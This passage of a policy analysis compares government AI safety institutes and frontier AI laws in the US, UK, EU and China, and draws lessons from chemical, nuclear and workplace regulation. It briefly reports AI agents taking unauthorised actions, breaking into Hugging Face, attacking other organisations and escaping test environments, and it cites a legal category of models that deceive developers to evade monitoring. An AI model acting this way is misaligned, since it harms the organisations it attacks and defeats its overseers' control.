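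The episode suggests that a public body is not automatically more careful than a company, so a public tester needs the same outside checks as the companies it tests. AISI did disclose the failure in detail and approach METR about an outside review, and in October it published a further analysis of why the main model behaved as it did.

### Staff, money and legal powers

CAISI does similar work with far less money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's, probably because it leaves out the loan. Both comparisons put AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million. If a top AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas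 estimates, hiring 15 would use all of CAISI's $15 million and leave nothing for computers.

The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the center is easier to follow under its old name.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical experts | Less than a third of AISI's total | Over 140, of whom over 40 work on AI safety |
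| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10–15 million | Part of the European Commission's spending |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Response to a bad result | Tell the developer, advise the government, publish | Tell the developer and advise the government; the White House restricted publication in June 2026 | Order changes, restrict a model or impose a fine |

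The EU has the strongest powers but may lack the people to use them. Its AI Office has 140 staff members, according to a Commission answer to a member of the European Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast, a trade publication, expects new hires to bring the total to about 165. A Pour Demain study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, whereas the AI Office also promotes AI in health, robotics and science.

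Good testers also need officials who listen to them. AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works with the UK's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's work, some of which is classified. Transformer also describes CAISI's staff as among the best technical people in Washington, so CAISI seems to lack money and authority more than talent.

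### Dependence on developers and the risk of capture

AISI can switch off a model's safeguards because the developers treat it as a "trusted testing partner". Developers could withdraw that trust, and a tester that annoys a developer might get the next model later or have less time to examine it. This gives testers a reason to be tactful, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report low pollution.

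Governments' expertise in AI safety comes largely from the companies whose systems they assess. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, and the EU's safety unit recruited one of its first members from Google, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from a leading developer would lose many of the people who can tell a good test from a bad one. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. His links to Anthropic were part of the reason, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job.

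CAISI's official duties are a better reason to suspect industry capture than its staff's previous employers. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. NIST, its parent body, also assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Because CAISI has to defend American models against foreign regulation, it has a reason to avoid publishing bad news about them.

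Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The ban evidently had exceptions, because CAISI has since published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Officials may have had a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help criminals. But Americans can now read their government's findings on Chinese models more easily than its findings on the models they use.

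There is also substantial evidence against capture. AISI published unwelcome results about the newest model from OpenAI, on which it depends for access, and about Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its July accident. The American government has blocked Anthropic's products and dismissed an official for being too close to the company. A government captured by Anthropic would be unlikely to do either. In Washington, the testers seem to be losing influence more to politicians and their advisers, some of whom favour the industry, than to the developers they test.

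This is harder to judge for earlier years, because outsiders could not have known if AISI had softened a finding. In December 2025, its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

### What became of the governments' promises

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising the risk of serious harm from frontier AI and promising to cooperate, but the promise was too general to break. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 was more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit, in February 2025, produced no agreed thresholds, and the United States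 and the UK did not sign its main declaration. Some developers had by then published their own thresholds, so on this point the companies did more than the governments.

The UK has been more consistent about its institute. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that followed has kept it, though it renamed it the AI Security Institute.

American policy has changed most often. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months later. Anthropic's pledge to pause, first published in September 2023, lasted about twice as long.

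In early May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and gave the government much less time to examine each model than an earlier draft had, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Officials then negotiated with the companies over benchmarks, timetables and who could have access at home and abroad. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that they had finished a voluntary testing framework by early August. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

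The June order also gave the main work to other agencies. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not learn what the government found in its model. The administration's support for CAISI has also been mostly verbal. In January the White House's science director told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported, but by late November its regular budget was still about $10 million.

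The EU and Colorado passed binding laws and then retreated from parts of them. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that would depend on whether technical standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is a reasonable case for the delay, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. The delay also did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and a Council of the EU document shows that the original proposal would have put more systems under the office's supervision.

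Colorado gave up more when its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, while lawsuits against the act from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. The new law is based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

The UK still has no law on frontier AI, although Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quotes thinks he overstated this,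 because a developer that copies material without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also has nothing to do with whether a model is safe, and it wouldn't stop a company from training one abroad and selling it in Britain.

Days later, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws protecting children in British factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. Britain now has inspectors for AI but no law for them to enforce.

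On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. AISI had told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check developers' work, but at home he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, two and a half years after the governments in Seoul promised to work on thresholds.

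### When officials misuse their powers

Even a competent and consistent government could use safety powers against a company it dislikes. Two disputes with Anthropic show why people worry about this.

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can buy from someone else if it doesn't like a supplier's terms, but this label marks the supplier as a danger to the military. Trump and his defence secretary also announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools within six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports, and two lawsuits were still open in May. Meanwhile, CAISI was renewing its testing agreement with Anthropic. If developers can lose government business by refusing to drop a safety limit, they have a reason not to set such limits.

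Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label seems to have remained after the quarrel ended elsewhere in government. On 1 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic", but two days later a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply chain risk. Both statements come from *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post that cites Axios, so they deserve some caution.

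The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable are a less clear case. AISI's findings on Mythos suggest that a government could have had good reason to restrict access to it. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among officials, advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its results apparently had little influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Anthropic wasn't the only company affected, as the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

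Without published criteria or a written explanation, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for security or political reasons, though none of this shows that they acted out of spite. This uncertainty supports the Cato Institute's call for written limits on the government's powers.

### A record that would settle it

Institutes' competence would be easiest to judge if they recorded their conclusions before each release, including what they expected the next generation of models to do. They could keep sensitive details secret until they were safe to publish. After two or three years, anyone could count how often an institute had found a danger that the developer had missed, and how often a model had surprised the institute. AISI's Astra result belongs in the first count and its Zero Energy forecast in the second. If most of the serious findings still came from developers, there would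 be little reason to move the checking to a public agency.

A government would show that it can keep its commitments by maintaining a burdensome rule through an election and intense lobbying, and by applying it even to a company the government favours. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may become the best example, because they survived the 2026 changes. The EU faces another test on 2 December 2027, when it must either apply its rules for high-risk systems or explain a second delay.

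## Do safety laws change what AI developers do?

A safety law may change very little if it only requires what companies were already doing. This is a concern with laws on frontier AI because their central duty, publishing a safety framework, began as a company practice. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but it still wanted a law because not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

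### Four laws and what they require

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

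All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies it covers | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
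| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summary of training content |
| What they send to the authority | Serious incidents; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Serious incidents; documents on request; a safety framework if they follow the Code of Practice |
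| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as New York | Under the Code, from two days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
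| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State attorney general, with the emergency management agency | The Commission's AI Office |

Penalties in the EU and California differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a violation in California.

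### From company policy to legal duty

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally. A framework that covers all ten with weak policies probably still meets this requirement, because the law sets no minimum standard for a threshold or a safeguard.

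Under SB 53, California can now seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, for example by skipping a hacking test it promised to run before every release. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. If the company had skipped the test in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission might have had a case if customers were misled. Falsely claiming to have run the test would be a further violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk either, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

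The law also makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. xAI gave no clear explanation when it removed its capability thresholds in August 2025. A large developer that did this today would have to publish one. The explanation doesn't need the state's approval, though, so a company can still drop a promise if it does so openly.

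Deception law rewards companies for promising as little as possible, and SB 53 only partly fixes this. Large developers must now publish something, but it can still be vague. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had crossed such a threshold. Because the law punishes broken promises, it might even encourage companies to make looser ones. xAI changed several commitments from "will" to "may" a month before California's governor signed SB 53, though the timing may be a coincidence.

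Somebody also has to find out that a company has broken its framework. California protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only those responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no equivalent protection, judging by the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act does let its new office make further rules, including on what developers must report, whereas California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

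Illinois will require developers to be audited once a year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but let the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, although the payment can't depend on the result. The audit measures the developer against its own framework, so a developer with a poor framework could pass.

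### What the EU adds

The EU's Code of Practice goes further because it specifies what a good framework contains. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares it with the American and Chinese rules. Under the Code, a developer of a model with systemic risk must have a framework before it puts the model on the market. The framework sorts risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what current models can do. The developer also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds its highest tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare. During development, it runs lighter tests at set points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

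The Code covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to reduce the model's risks, so it does not have to accept the developer's view of what is safe enough. California's attorney general can mainly check whether the company did what it said it would.

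### Which incidents a developer must report

California requires a report only after a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm (with the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage);
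- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke this.

Legislators weakened an earlier version of the bill, limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

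This definition may leave out the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so OpenAI would probably have owed California a report only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could still be disputing whether that happened long after California's 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois have a shorter deadline but use nearly the same definition, so the shorter deadline won't help with incidents the definition leaves out.

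Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the EU reports of incidents in which their models escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with other deadlines for other harms. It does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

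### China's registration system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register their generative AI models with regulators and pass a security assessment before launching public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests across 31 categories of risk.

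None of the four Western laws requires a company to get approval before every release, so China's system is stricter in this respect. But that system is designed mainly to control content and protect ordinary users. A model could give politically acceptable answers, pass the assessment and still be very good at hacking. Its rules also apply to services for the public, so they would not obviously cover a model that attacked another company during an internal test.

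Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously, at least in official documents. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding. The national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

Chinese developers' own policies are harder to judge. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that also asks signatories to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields.

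The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework, a template for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" call for more protection, and its "red lines" can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but hasn't published the results. Zhipu AI promised a framework at the Seoul summit and Minimax joined the pledge later, but neither had published one by the end of 2025.

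Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. If regulators did both, China would have a check before release and written limits on dangerous capabilities. Currently, a Chinese developer can satisfy the registration rules without publicly disclosing when it would consider a model too dangerous to release.

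### Before and after the laws

Companies' safety frameworks are poor evidence that the laws changed anything, because all 12 that METR counted by December 2025 appeared before SB 53 took effect. Most appeared in 2025, the year of the EU's Code and SB 53, so the companies may have been preparing for laws they expected. But they were also under pressure to keep the promise they had made at Seoul.

SB 53 also did not stop companies from weakening their frameworks. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It published its reasons, as the law requires, but it had also explained earlier changes when no law required it to.

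System cards offer a slightly better test. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their risk assessments and the results by the day they release a new frontier model, and they can do so in a system card. OpenAI and Anthropic already published cards, so their cards are weak evidence of the law's effect. xAI's record would be more informative because the company released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025. If every major xAI release since the duty began came with a risk summary on launch day, the law would be a plausible reason, although the company may also have been responding to embarrassing criticism over Grok 4.

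Safety laws have most clearly changed what companies tell the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the Commission under a duty that did not exist before August 2025. But Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. One reason, she said, is that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't fix that unless developers also monitor their agents properly.

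Both companies were also subject to SB 53 and the EU's duties when their agents attacked other organisations in 2026. Their published frameworks did not prevent those attacks. The laws may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Another EU duty gives stronger evidence that rules alone may not be enough. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, though they got extra time for models already on the market. A year later, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary. Some may have been relying on the extra time, but many developers seem not to have treated the duty as urgent before anyone could enforce it.

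### Requests, investigations and penalties

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. In some of the requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The letters to 30 companies covered training data and copyright. Arab 48 reports that the Commission contacted Chinese companies, among others, and notes that a request is not a finding that the company broke the law.

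A request must set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. When asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

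Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO reports that officials were still analysing the answers to the first round, and that Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step.

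The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to gather evidence and hear a company's defence, so the absence of fines is weak evidence about whether companies are complying. Without a fine, developers also don't yet know how strictly the Commission will interpret the rules.

Outsiders will find it harder to follow enforcement in California. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the public has no right to see incident reports or the summaries of internal risk. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027. Virkkunen said several American states were investigating the agent incidents but didn't say which laws they were using. New York and Illinois can't have penalised anyone under their new laws, which aren't in force yet.

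### Comparisons that could isolate a law's effect

The best evidence would come from companies that had no framework until a law required one. Mistral is a promising case. It pledged a framework at Seoul, signed the EU's Code and still had no published framework in mid-2026. If it published one soon after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the threat of a fine would be a likely cause. If it didn't, the law might still have worked, because Mistral could have given a framework to the AI Office, as the Code requires, without the public seeing it.

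Researchers could also compare a company's reports before and after its revenue passes the $500 million threshold in California's law. Below the threshold, a frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The year after passing it, the developer must also have a framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. However, few companies train frontier models with revenue below the threshold, and a growing company might improve its safety reporting anyway.

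Some duties are useful because companies had little reason to perform them voluntarily. For example, developers gain no publicity from regular summaries of the risks from internal use, because they send them to officials in confidence. The summaries would be much better evidence of the law's effect if officials recorded whether companies had already done the underlying assessments or had started them because of the law.

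The EU's timetable can also help separate the effect of a duty from that of a penalty. Suppose 10 of the 30 companies without training summaries had published them by August 2027. If similar companies had rarely done so in the year before the Commission's letters, enforcement would probably be a large part of the reason.

The effect of Illinois's audit requirement will be harder to study because the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, more than a year before Illinois requires them to. A large developer that stayed out of the accord would be a better test, particularly if it had never used an outside auditor before 2028.

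### The cost of overlapping laws

Critics object that each state adds another set of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard".

So far, the three state laws on frontier AI have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer can write one framework for all three states and use one system card for each release. It can also meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

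Some duplication remains. From 2028, a large developer covered by all three laws might have to send 12 summaries of internal risk a year, one to each state every three months, although much of the text could be the same. It would also have to renew its ownership statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, pay for an audit and contribute to the Illinois agency's costs. These duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Assigning five engineers to the work at $1 million each would cost such a company at most 1% of its revenue.

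Fragmentation could get worse, because New York's office can add reporting requirements and other states may want their own audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it presents them as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A federal rule could remove much of the duplication even without preemption, because all three states can let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

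## What other hazardous industries show about company and government oversight

The benefits of AI safety laws are harder to measure than their costs, because even California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year. Other hazardous industries have decades of accident and pollution records, and together they have tried most ways of dividing safety oversight between companies and governments. None closely resembles AI, but they offer better evidence than AI can yet on whether industry pledges work without penalties and what happens when a regulator lets a manufacturer check its own product.

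### A chemical industry pledge without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution.

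Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how and by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. AI developers that agreed to pause together would have the same problem.

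King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 chemical companies, until 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They then compared each facility's releases with the releases expected for its size and line of business.

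The members started out dirtier than similar non-members and improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total might have called the programme a success.

King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, worked as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look like careful ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two ways self-regulation can fail: poor performers may join to benefit from the group's reputation (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once they share that reputation (moral hazard). In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) also found that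 Responsible Care had collective action problems in Australia.

The evidence that the programme did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it might miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured toxic releases, so it can't show whether members had fewer accidents or prepared better for emergencies.

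The results also cover only the programme's early years. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that by 2002 the association had introduced a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The White House accord on AI improves on the original Responsible Care by including outside auditors from the start, but it is no stronger on penalties.

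### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

American nuclear companies seem to have had more success in policing themselves. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). For *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees interviewed more than 100 people about what followed. He describes the industry's earlier safety practices as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement.

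INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Roughly every two years it sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other nuclear companies. They spend about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work, and INPO then grades the plant. The visitors run similar plants, so they know where to look. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives.

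The operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

Rees's title refers to the companies' shared reputation. Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant, so even a well-run company had a strong reason to care how badly others were run. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but there were far more of them and they competed with one another. Most nuclear companies, by contrast, were local monopolies whose prices the government regulated, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked.

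INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The NRC's backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner INPO had pressed to improve for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's chairman and president left the following year.

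Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. It's hard to know how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and researchers have no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts, and operators had just seen another operator lose an expensive reactor. Clark, an executive at the company that owned it, wrote that a utility's responsibility for safety "cannot be delegated away and is not diminished by regulation", as quoted in American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI*.

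Peer inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years without INPO or the NRC noticing.

### Random government inspections in California

Researchers can test government inspection more reliably, because a regulator can choose workplaces at random. Inspectors normally go where something has already gone wrong, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than others whether or not the visits help. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

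The inspected workplaces had about 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries, so the inspections may have prevented some of the more serious ones. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on jobs or wages and no fall in sales or credit ratings.

An inspector points out hazards, can fine the employer and orders it to fix what is wrong, and the study can't separate the effects of these actions. Employers at the uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might come one day, so the 9% measures the effect of a visit, not how dangerous those workplaces would be if California had no inspectors. The companies each had a single plant, according to Harvard's summary (2012), and a large company with its own safety department might gain less. Levine's claim that such inspections save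 employers billions of dollars a year therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by the same team, which studied federal inspections at workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate. The team estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

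Some of this should carry over to AI, at least for checks of procedure. But there are too few frontier developers to inspect half of them at random and compare the results. An agency could instead inspect randomly chosen teams within each developer, then compare how often the AI agents of inspected and uninspected teams later exceeded their limits. Teams talk to one another, which would weaken the comparison, but the results would still be better evidence than anyone has now.

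### Making companies plan for their own risks

Inspectors need rules to enforce, and the kind of rule that works depends on the industry. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes three kinds. If companies are much alike, a regulator can require them all to use the same equipment or method. If it can measure the result it wants, such as cleaner wastewater, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies differ and the result is hard to measure, it can require each company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach management-based regulation.

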